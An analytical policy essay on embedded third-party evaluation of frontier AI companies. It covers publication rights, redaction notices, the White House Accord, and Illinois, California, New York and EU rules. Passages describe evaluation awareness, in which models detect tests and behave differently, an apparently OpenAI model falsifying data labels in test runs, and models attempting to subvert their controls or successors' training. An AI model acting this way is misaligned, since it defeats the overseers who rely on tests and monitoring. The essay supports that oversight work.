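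Bak-Coleman's objection also strengthens the case for publishing evidence, although he does not draw that conclusion. An evaluator's freely stated opinion can satisfy a reader who distrusts only the company, but a reader who also distrusts the evaluator needs evidence to check. Payment by the company makes the evaluator harder to trust. Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

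### What an evaluator leaves out

Company review can also affect a report before anyone at the company reads it. An evaluator who expects an argument over a harsh sentence may, perhaps without noticing, write a milder one or avoid a question that would annoy the people who grant access. Neither redactions nor a disclosure of limits would reveal this self-censorship, because they show only what the company withheld or removed.

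The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. The signatories of the September letter thought retaliation likely enough to ask for protection against lawsuits and loss of funding, but they did not describe any cases. The closest example involves employees. About a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety oversight bodies. They said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal. If conduct that was acceptable a month earlier could now get people fired, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed.

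Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Employees who work with evaluators would therefore have had good reason to take notice of the dismissals. The letter shows how an unclear rule can silence more people than a strict one, because people who don't know exactly what is forbidden also avoid saying things that are allowed. It is not evidence about how the company's agreements with embedded assessors work, since it predates them and comes from people in a dispute with the company.

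OpenAI's pilot could cause the same problem. Apollo has said publicly that it must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". An employee is unlikely to go through the company to complain about a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list, which helps when the assessors already know whom to ask for.

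A defender of company review could answer that removing the company's right of approval would not end self-censorship, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has reason to be gentle even if nobody at the company sees the draft. This is a good objection to removing approval as the only reform. It is weaker against the letter, because the signatories combined editorial control with secure funding and more than one evaluator. If METR softened a finding about a model and another evaluator did not, readers could compare the two reports and ask why they differed.

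### Favourable reports as publicity

A company can also gain simply from being evaluated. The News International thought the famous names on the September letter would press the companies to carry out their offer and keep it from becoming a one-off public relations gesture. Olson cited what she called the "largely toothless" Oversight Board at Meta, an outside panel that reviews the company's content decisions, as an example of how self-regulation can fail in technology.

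A company that can block reports could mislead the public even if every published report were accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, five reassuring and five alarming. If the company blocks four of the alarming ones, the public sees five reassuring reports and one alarming one. Readers would conclude that the models are fairly safe, although the evaluators' findings were evenly split.

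Of the arrangements the companies have described, only Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators would let a company publish reassuring reports and withhold alarming ones. Redactions can have a similar but weaker effect if they remove more of the alarming passages than of the reassuring ones. Readers can't detect this from the length of the redactions, so an evaluator would have to tell them whether the missing evidence was mostly alarming or reassuring.

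Whether a report is good publicity also depends on the audience. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quoted, thought Amodei was sincere in proposing new rules but added that they would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up its own research alarmed people who worry about safety, but an investor could read it as a sign that the company was winning. An unflattering report is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, at least when the concern it raises is that the product is too capable.

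A week after Anthropic announced METR's new access, Evelyn Aswad asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), written for the legal and policy site Just Security. Even complete freedom to publish would not settle that question, because METR can tell the public that a risk is too high but can't make Anthropic reduce it. Publication works as oversight only if someone with power over the company, such as its board, its customers or a government, reads the report and acts. The companies can fairly reply that this is a reason to publish more and to pass laws, and Amodei has called for legislation. But until such laws exist, a company can cite its evaluators as evidence of its caution while remaining free to ignore them.

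### The gap between pledge and practice

The critics' best-documented argument is that the companies have not kept their promises, since both the promises and many of the aud.its' terms are public. Critics of OpenAI's pilot compared Altman's promise of employee-like access with what Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce received. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

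Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Their judgement carries some weight because they know which systems people inside the company use to assess risk and can tell when an outsider lacks them. They were also judging what access assessors ought to have, and a narrower project might not need it. Access to Slack, for example, is unnecessary for studying a model's internal computations but probably necessary for finding out whether managers ignored a warning.

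OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors also have a way to get official statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, and such access would make the pilot more useful than most earlier outside testing. But Altman's pledge already set a standard, the access an employee has, and anyone can compare the assessors' access with it without waiting for the industry to agree on best practice.

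Most of these complaints are more about access than publication, though assessors can't publish what they never learn. Apollo's terms also bar its team from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Still, critics can more easily accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise about publication, because Amodei's pledge explicitly covered publication and Altman's did not.

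Anthropic's best defence is that METR could publish its "key findings", as Amodei had promised. A critic who expected METR to publish the evidence too was asking for something the September letter required but Amodei had not clearly offered.

### Where the critics disagree

Mowshowitz agrees with the complaint about Altman's pledge but does not conclude that the pilot is worthless. In his post of 28 November, he said people should be happy about it because OpenAI had acted voluntarily and had chosen credible partners for valuable work. He feared that OpenAI was retreating from its stronger promise, and hoped it would instead use the pilot as a step towards keeping that promise. He was somewhat encouraged by the company's later decision to publish data on how well its models predict text, which helps outsiders follow the pace of progress.

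Mowshowitz was less approving of Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI, which looked to him a lot like contract work. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. He noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if the work is a commercial service, it seems to conflict with the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant business between an evaluator and a frontier company.

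The letter's signatories are less favourable to embedding than Mowshowitz, but they support it on their conditions and say it should complement greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers. Cotra also thinks outside evaluators can be valuable, but doubts that they can verify much yet. Bak-Coleman questions whether the public can regard the organisations that wrote the conditions as independent, so a company that met every other condition might not satisfy him if it chose its evaluators from the same circle.

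The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and rejects the whole approach. The writer wants to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, and argues that evaluations became the AI safety community's flagship project and ended up helping the AI companies. The essay names METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute as leading examples, and describes evaluators as outsiders who already publish their findings. More freedom to publish would therefore not answer the objection. More credible evaluations might even make things worse if they reassure the public while companies race ahead.

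The disagreement over OpenAI's pilot is partly about whether a limited programme will grow. Mowshowitz's position makes sense if such programmes tend to expand as evaluators gain the company's trust and the public learns what to ask for. If the company is likely to stop after the first phase because it has already received the credit, rejecting the pilot makes more sense. Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, so the terms of any second phase should provide the first real evidence in the spring of 2027.

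## The evaluators' case for accepting limits they can disclose

Apollo Research is taking part in OpenAI's pilot even though it has said the terms do not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Several evaluators similarly think restricted access is worth having if they can tell readers what the restrictions were. Some of their staff signed the September letter, so they evidently don't consider such terms ideal.

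### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's essay *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage AI risk.

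The first reason is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it to the public. A misaligned model might start running somewhere in the company without authorisation, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo Research has also warned that internal models may have permission to change code and run commands, and that staff may discover what a model can do by using it rather than by testing it.

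Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with a copy of the final model still could not tell whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs, or whether anyone responds to the alerts.

The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and act differently afterwards. That would undermine an assumption behind all testing, stated in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), that what a model does in a test is informative about what it will do in use. In an early example from the paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 recognised a test and decided against misbehaving.

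Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Astra also expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and Apollo had only three days for the work and could see the model's written reasoning on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A reader who saw only the rates would think that OpenAI had almost eliminated the falsification.

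Embedded evaluators can look beyond tests, at the records of a model's training and of its ordinary work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) explains what they would look for. Its subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the company's controls. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue:

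1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An outsider who has only the final model can test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. The first and third depend on records that only the company has.

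Apollo Research says that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have caught it. OpenAI's own employees had all the access an evaluator could ask for, and they did not prevent the attack. Apollo also accepts that developers know more about their own training runs than outsiders feasibly could, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which are not central to building or selling a product. An evaluator can develop those skills and use them at several companies, but only if outside review becomes normal practice.

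Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it hopes to do the work. But evaluators are not the only ones who complain about final-model testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access they need for rigorous testing.

### What an investigator needs after an incident

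Access matters even more after something has gone wrong and investigators need to find out why a model did what it did. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. It covered the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

Part of the proposal concerns root causes. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. To do this, they would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need interviews with staff, as well as complete transcripts or the environments in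 which the agents had worked.

An investigator with only some of these could easily reach the wrong conclusion. A transcript records what an agent did once, and the investigator has to run the model again to learn whether it tends to do the same thing elsewhere. Neither the transcript nor the new runs would reveal that an engineer had noticed a warning sign in training and decided to continue, so the list also includes interviews.

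METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Speed is a practical reason to accept limits, because an investigator who holds out for every transcript may start work after the company has changed the models and the staff have forgotten the details. In the meantime, the public would have to rely on the company's account. But a narrow investigation can mislead people if they take it for a full one, so the investigator has to say which questions it left open.

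### From a disclaimer to a statement of limits

METR was already worried about this kind of misunderstanding when it had much less access. It used to say that its informal, confidential work with AI companies was not an audit. Without that disclaimer, people might have assumed that a model had passed some kind of inspection because METR had tried it. But the disclaimer gave readers no way to judge what METR had learned.

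METR's recent reports are more informative because they state the conditions of the work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, states that the review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. It also states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and that METR did not change any conclusions during the company's review. The work began under older terms, before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and the reviewers expected future work to have different terms.

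Readers can learn from this statement that nothing was redacted, which is reassuring, and that the assessment relied on a single company document, which is a reason for caution. But the company's right to veto the report is a serious weakness, because blocking the report also blocks the statement of limits inside it. Disclosing limits works only if the evaluator is free to announce that an assessment took place and that the company stopped the report.

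### Disclosure of limits as a principle

Under this principle, evaluators may accept restrictions on what they see and publish only if they can tell readers about those restrictions. Apollo Research called OpenAI's agreement to this condition an essential part of the arrangement when it announced its pilot in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Like the companies, Apollo Research thinks an outsider can make a developer's claims more credible even if the outsider reports only a conclusion. But how much credibility this adds depends on how closely the outsider looked. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Readers can't tell a thorough assessment from a weak one unless evaluators describe the conditions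 they worked under.

An evaluator needs to disclose more than its redactions. The terms Apollo announced, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow it to name questions it could not assess and to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something Apollo's team learned from employees. Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A sentence such as "we could not examine the training data" may matter more than a page of redactions, because redactions would not show readers that a whole line of inquiry was missing.

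Transluce applies this principle to access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It already discloses that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and refers readers to its Independence and Transparency Policy for how it protects its independence. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A common format should make it easier to compare evaluators' conditions across companies.

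Publishing refused requests could also make OpenAI less willing to refuse reasonable ones, particularly if a competitor has granted the same request. This pressure depends on evaluators asking for things the company might refuse. If they request only what it is likely to grant, their report will list few or no refusals, even though they may have seen very little.

Evaluators should still turn down work when the restrictions are too severe for disclosure to fix. For example, if a company let evaluators see only the tests that a model had passed, disclosing the selection would not make the results useful. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research does not accept work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research.

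### Apollo's complaint about its own pilot

Within three weeks of the pilot's announcement, Apollo publicly complained about its scope. Apollo had planned to study training, testing and internal use. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported on 4 December. OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

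Apollo's early disclosure is good evidence that at least one evaluator will use its right to speak while it still depends on the company for access. It also partly addresses the worry that a company gets good publicity when it announces an assessment, while the assessment's limits come out months later in a technical report. OpenAI still has time to widen the scope, and outsiders can press it to do so.

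The episode is weaker evidence that disclosure settles disputes, because outsiders now have two accounts of the same agreement and no easy way to choose between them. Apollo's complaint is plausible because its announcement had described four areas of work, but readers would need the exact terms to know whether OpenAI broke an agreement or interpreted a vague one narrowly. An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing the agreed scope before starting work.

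### What a reader can learn from a redaction notice

Readers may learn little about risk even from an undisputed notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of assessments concern a model with a serious problem. The company heavily redacts the report in 60 percent of those cases, and in 30 percent of the cases without a serious problem, where it is protecting ordinary trade secrets. Out of 100 assessments, the numbers would be as follows.

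| Invented example | Heavy redaction | Little or no redaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No serious problem | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

A reader who learns only that the company redacted a report heavily knows that it is one of the 36 in the first column. Twelve of those concern a serious problem, so the probability rises from 20 percent to about 33 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

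(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33

The notice should worry the reader somewhat, but a serious problem is still less likely than not. If the evaluator reports little or no redaction, the probability of one falls to 8 in 64, or 12.5 percent.

Now suppose the company redacts every report heavily. All 100 assessments come with the same notice and 20 of them concern a serious problem, so a reader who sees the notice still puts the chance of a serious problem at 20 percent. The notice is accurate but useless as a warning. A company could adopt this policy to hide bad news among the harmless cuts, or because its lawyers prefer to remove everything that is not already public.

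An explanation from the evaluator would help even then. Suppose the evaluator can also say whether the missing evidence made the risk look worse, and would say so in 15 of the 20 cases with a serious problem and 10 of the 80 without one. A reader who sees this statement should now put the probability of a serious problem at 15 in 25, or 60 percent. Without the statement, it would be 5 in 75, or about 7 percent. Evaluators therefore have good reason to insist on the right to explain how redactions affect their conclusions, and not settle for a notice that the company made some. But a company may object to the explanation too, arguing that it hints at the secret.

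Redaction notices could also change how much companies redact. In the original example, a company with no serious problem benefits from redacting lightly because readers become less suspicious. If most such companies did so, heavy redaction would look worse, and the others would have more reason to redact less. Trade secrets limit this effect, since a report that shows no serious problem may still contain details a competitor would want.

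In practice, readers don't know the percentages. Evaluators have published only a few reports on Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody can reliably tell which of them concerned a serious problem. A notice of heavy redaction is a reason to ask questions, but nobody can yet calculate how likely it is to indicate a serious problem.

### What disclosure can replace

If evaluators can freely disclose the limits on their work, readers no longer have to take the company's word that it removed nothing important. This helps when the evidence must stay secret, as with instructions for making a virus. Disclosure also keeps readers from mistaking a weak test for a clean result. Apollo's warning about Astra did this without revealing anything OpenAI would need to protect.

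But the evaluator can disclose only the limits it knows about. If nobody mentions an earlier incident or a second set of monitoring records, the evaluator can't ask for them or report a refusal. Employees can come across such things by searching internal systems and talking to colleagues, but an evaluator with scoped access has less chance of finding them. The more its access is restricted, the less complete its list of limits is likely to be.

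Disclosing limits is also a poor substitute for evidence the company could safely publish. Cotra's objection to building safety standards on opaque judgement still applies when an evaluator is candid about the opacity. Transluce, like the AI Evaluator Forum, says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight.

Disclosing limits also doesn't answer the question that the evaluator was unable to study. Researchers at Nightingale think the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive result, EconoTimes reported. Apollo could then honestly report that it does not know whether OpenAI's models would act against their developers. A right to disclose limits doesn't determine what should happen next. OpenAI could delay a model because the question was still open, or continue because nobody had found a problem.

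## The case for setting the terms by standards and law

Apollo Research can complain publicly about its pilot because OpenAI agreed to let it. OpenAI could leave that permission out of the next contract, and another company could refuse to grant it at all. The main argument for setting the terms of AI audits by standards or law is that an evaluator's right to publish otherwise depends on the company's consent. The company is much richer and can always hire another evaluator, so an evaluator that insists on this right may lose the work to one that doesn't. A common rule would make the right non-negotiable. It would also protect companies that want to be open from competitors that don't.

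Any standard or law on these audits has to settle who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and what the public gets to read. American and European rule-makers have answered these questions differently and left some of them to the companies.

### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) also signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

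The Accord calls for four layers of "controls and audits", whose wording Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
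3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The auditor therefore reports to directors, and the companies did not promise to publish anything the auditor writes. The task is also narrow. An auditor who kept to its wording could approve controls that work as intended but are too weak, such as checks meant to cover only a small sample of what a company's AI agents do.

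The Accord has no legal force. According to Mascellino, Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. They disagree about how much remains to be done. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

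The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees the Accord. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) cited a White House account that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

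The Accord set no dates. The task force agreed some with the six companies on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them on 6 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

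The companies thus have four weeks to hire an auditor, and must do so a month before they have to settle the standards the auditor would check. The commitment about the board is also weaker than the others, because the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). As Stan pointed out, the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

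Such a short deadline favours evaluators the companies already know. OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling the Accord, so it may not need to hire anyone new. Meeting the deadline will show that a company has an auditor, but outsiders will need to know the contract's terms to judge what the auditor can find out.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses other companies' cybersecurity and AI practices, made the most detailed criticism of the Accord. Desai argued in Fortune on 6 November that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and customers and regulators would not know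 how much confidence to place in either.

Desai gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow assignment, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped design the controls, it is partly judging its own work. If the assignment left out the main risks, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. The Accord would not prevent either outcome.

Desai's remedies come from financial and cybersecurity auditing. Assessors would need minimum qualifications and would disclose their commercial relationships before starting. They would use defined criteria and explain their methods, and someone independent would review the quality of their work. Where appropriate, a recognised body could also accredit assessors, certifying that they are competent and impartial.

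Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain business from such rules. This is a reason for caution about the proposed solution more than about the problem the article identifies, since anyone can confirm that the Accord uses the word "independent" without defining it. Accreditation could favour firms that already know how to get it over small research groups that know more about the models. Desai partly anticipates this concern. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records, but Desai says neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess everything.

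The two professions have begun to combine their methods. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, the accountants' standard examination of a company's data controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. The service may help customers who are choosing an AI product, but it is less suited to finding out whether an unreleased model is working against its developer, because there is no agreed test for that.

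### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Only the Illinois law requires an audit. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | What the public must get |
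|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company, as the auditor's client | What the auditor needs to check compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | A summary of the audit, published by the company |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | No rule | No rule | The company's safety framework and reports on its models |
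| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No rule | No rule | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | The company, from qualified outsiders | Not specified, though some evaluators get free access | The most capable model versions, including some with few safeguards | Company summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 with large majorities in both parties, 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

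The law applies to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on these frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

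Illinois law partly defines auditor independence. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that the law sets standards for the audit and forbids the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. That would exclude an auditor who owned shares in Anthropic. But the developer still pays the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

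The public gets much less than the auditor's report. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring. Lawyers disagree about the rest. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, only the summary is public and regulators get a redacted version of the report, but others have read the law as making the redacted report public too. If MS Law Group is right, even the state would receive a report from which the company had already removed information. The law also exempts some of the information from Illinois' Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist might not be able to get it from the state either.

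The California and New York laws rely on disclosure by the companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts them with Illinois, which adds independent verification to the developer's own account. A developer in California must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it could comply by reporting that they had little involvement.

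SB 53 is more useful on redactions. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar rule in Illinois for developers' reports on their models. These rules resemble the disclosure of limits that Apollo Research demands, except that the company writes the explanation. An evaluator could tell readers that a removed passage had made the risk look worse, which a company is unlikely to volunteer.

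California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company whose summary made an evaluator's alarming findings sound reassuring might break this rule, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. But the attorney general would first have to learn what the evaluator had found.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The California, New York and Illinois laws now have nearly identical definitions, requirements and means of enforcement, except for Illinois's audit requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

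**The EU code.** Independent experts drafted the code of practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. It gives evaluators more access than any of the state laws do. Companies whose models could pose systemic risks agree to have qualified outsiders test them, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the models' most capable versions, the models' written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

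However, this access covers only the models, not the company's staff, internal messages or training records. Someone testing under the code could discover that a model gives dangerous advice but would struggle to find out whether managers had known.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in the development of their models, which is more than any state demands. OpenAI supports the bill, according to a Politico report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The bill would prevent a company from ending all such access after an unwelcome report. But a duty to admit evaluators leaves open who chooses them, who pays them, and who controls their reports. If Congress left those matters to contracts, a company could comply by admitting an evaluator of its choice on terms like those Apollo now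 criticises.

OpenAI announced its support for a law on 15 September, three days after Altman promised employee-like access. This counts modestly in the company's favour, because a law would bind it, unlike Altman's promise. But the law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company would give up little advantage by supporting it.

### Whether an auditor may publish over the company's objection

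None of the three state laws gives an auditor the right to address the public. Illinois makes the developer responsible for publishing the summary, and an auditor who thought the summary misleading could not sue the developer under the Act, because it gives private parties no right to sue. California and New York do not require an auditor. The Accord gives auditors access to a board committee but no right to address the public.

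State whistleblower protections do not fill the gap. California bars a developer from using contracts to stop its own employees who work on serious risks from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. A METR researcher with an Anthropic laptop is probably not covered, because the rule applies to the developer's employees. Even covered employees are protected only when they report to the authorities or certain people within the company, not when they publish a report.

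The EU code comes closest. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must meet several conditions, including following the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

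This reverses the usual position, because the company has to justify further delay and the evaluator does not need its approval. But the evaluator cannot enforce the company's promise in court, and the promise is part of the code's provisions on monitoring models after release. It would be difficult to apply to an embedded evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement to see an unreleased model or internal documents. Elsewhere in the code, existing confidentiality obligations still apply when companies pass evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office.

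Financial auditing shows that a law can protect an auditor's conclusion without letting the auditor publish a client's secrets. The law requires an American company with publicly traded shares to include its auditor's opinion, unaltered, in its annual report. If the company changes auditors, it must publicly disclose certain recent disagreements with the former auditor, and the former auditor states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Investors never see most of the evidence, but the company would find it hard to dismiss a critical auditor quietly.

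Legislators could adapt these rules for AI. They could require a developer to publish its auditor's conclusion unaltered, along with the auditor's statement of what was missing, and to explain any change of auditor. They could also name a regulator to read the full text and settle disputes over redactions, as the judge did in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. None of this depends on scientific agreement about how to test a frontier model.

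### An industry body on the model of FINRA

Some of the companies would rather have their own standards body than detailed legislation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He wanted a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing. By September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

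FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. Brokers pay for it through fees, but no broker picks its own examiner. A similar body for AI companies could change the answers to two of the four questions, since it would choose the examiners and the companies would fund them jointly.

FINRA's authority comes from the law, though. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A voluntary AI body would have neither mandatory membership nor a federal supervisor. A company that disliked a finding could leave, and the other members might weaken the rules to keep it from leaving. Hassabis's comparison therefore supports legislation as well as self-regulation.

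FINRA is also a poor precedent for publication. It publishes disciplinary actions, and investors can look up a broker's record, but its routine examinations are generally confidential. An AI body that worked the same way might investigate the companies thoroughly and tell the public little unless it disciplined one of them.

Musk suggested a different arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills to do this and a reason to look hard for faults. But Anthropic and OpenAI want to protect their trade secrets from rivals most of all, so they would probably give them less access than they would give an independent evaluator.

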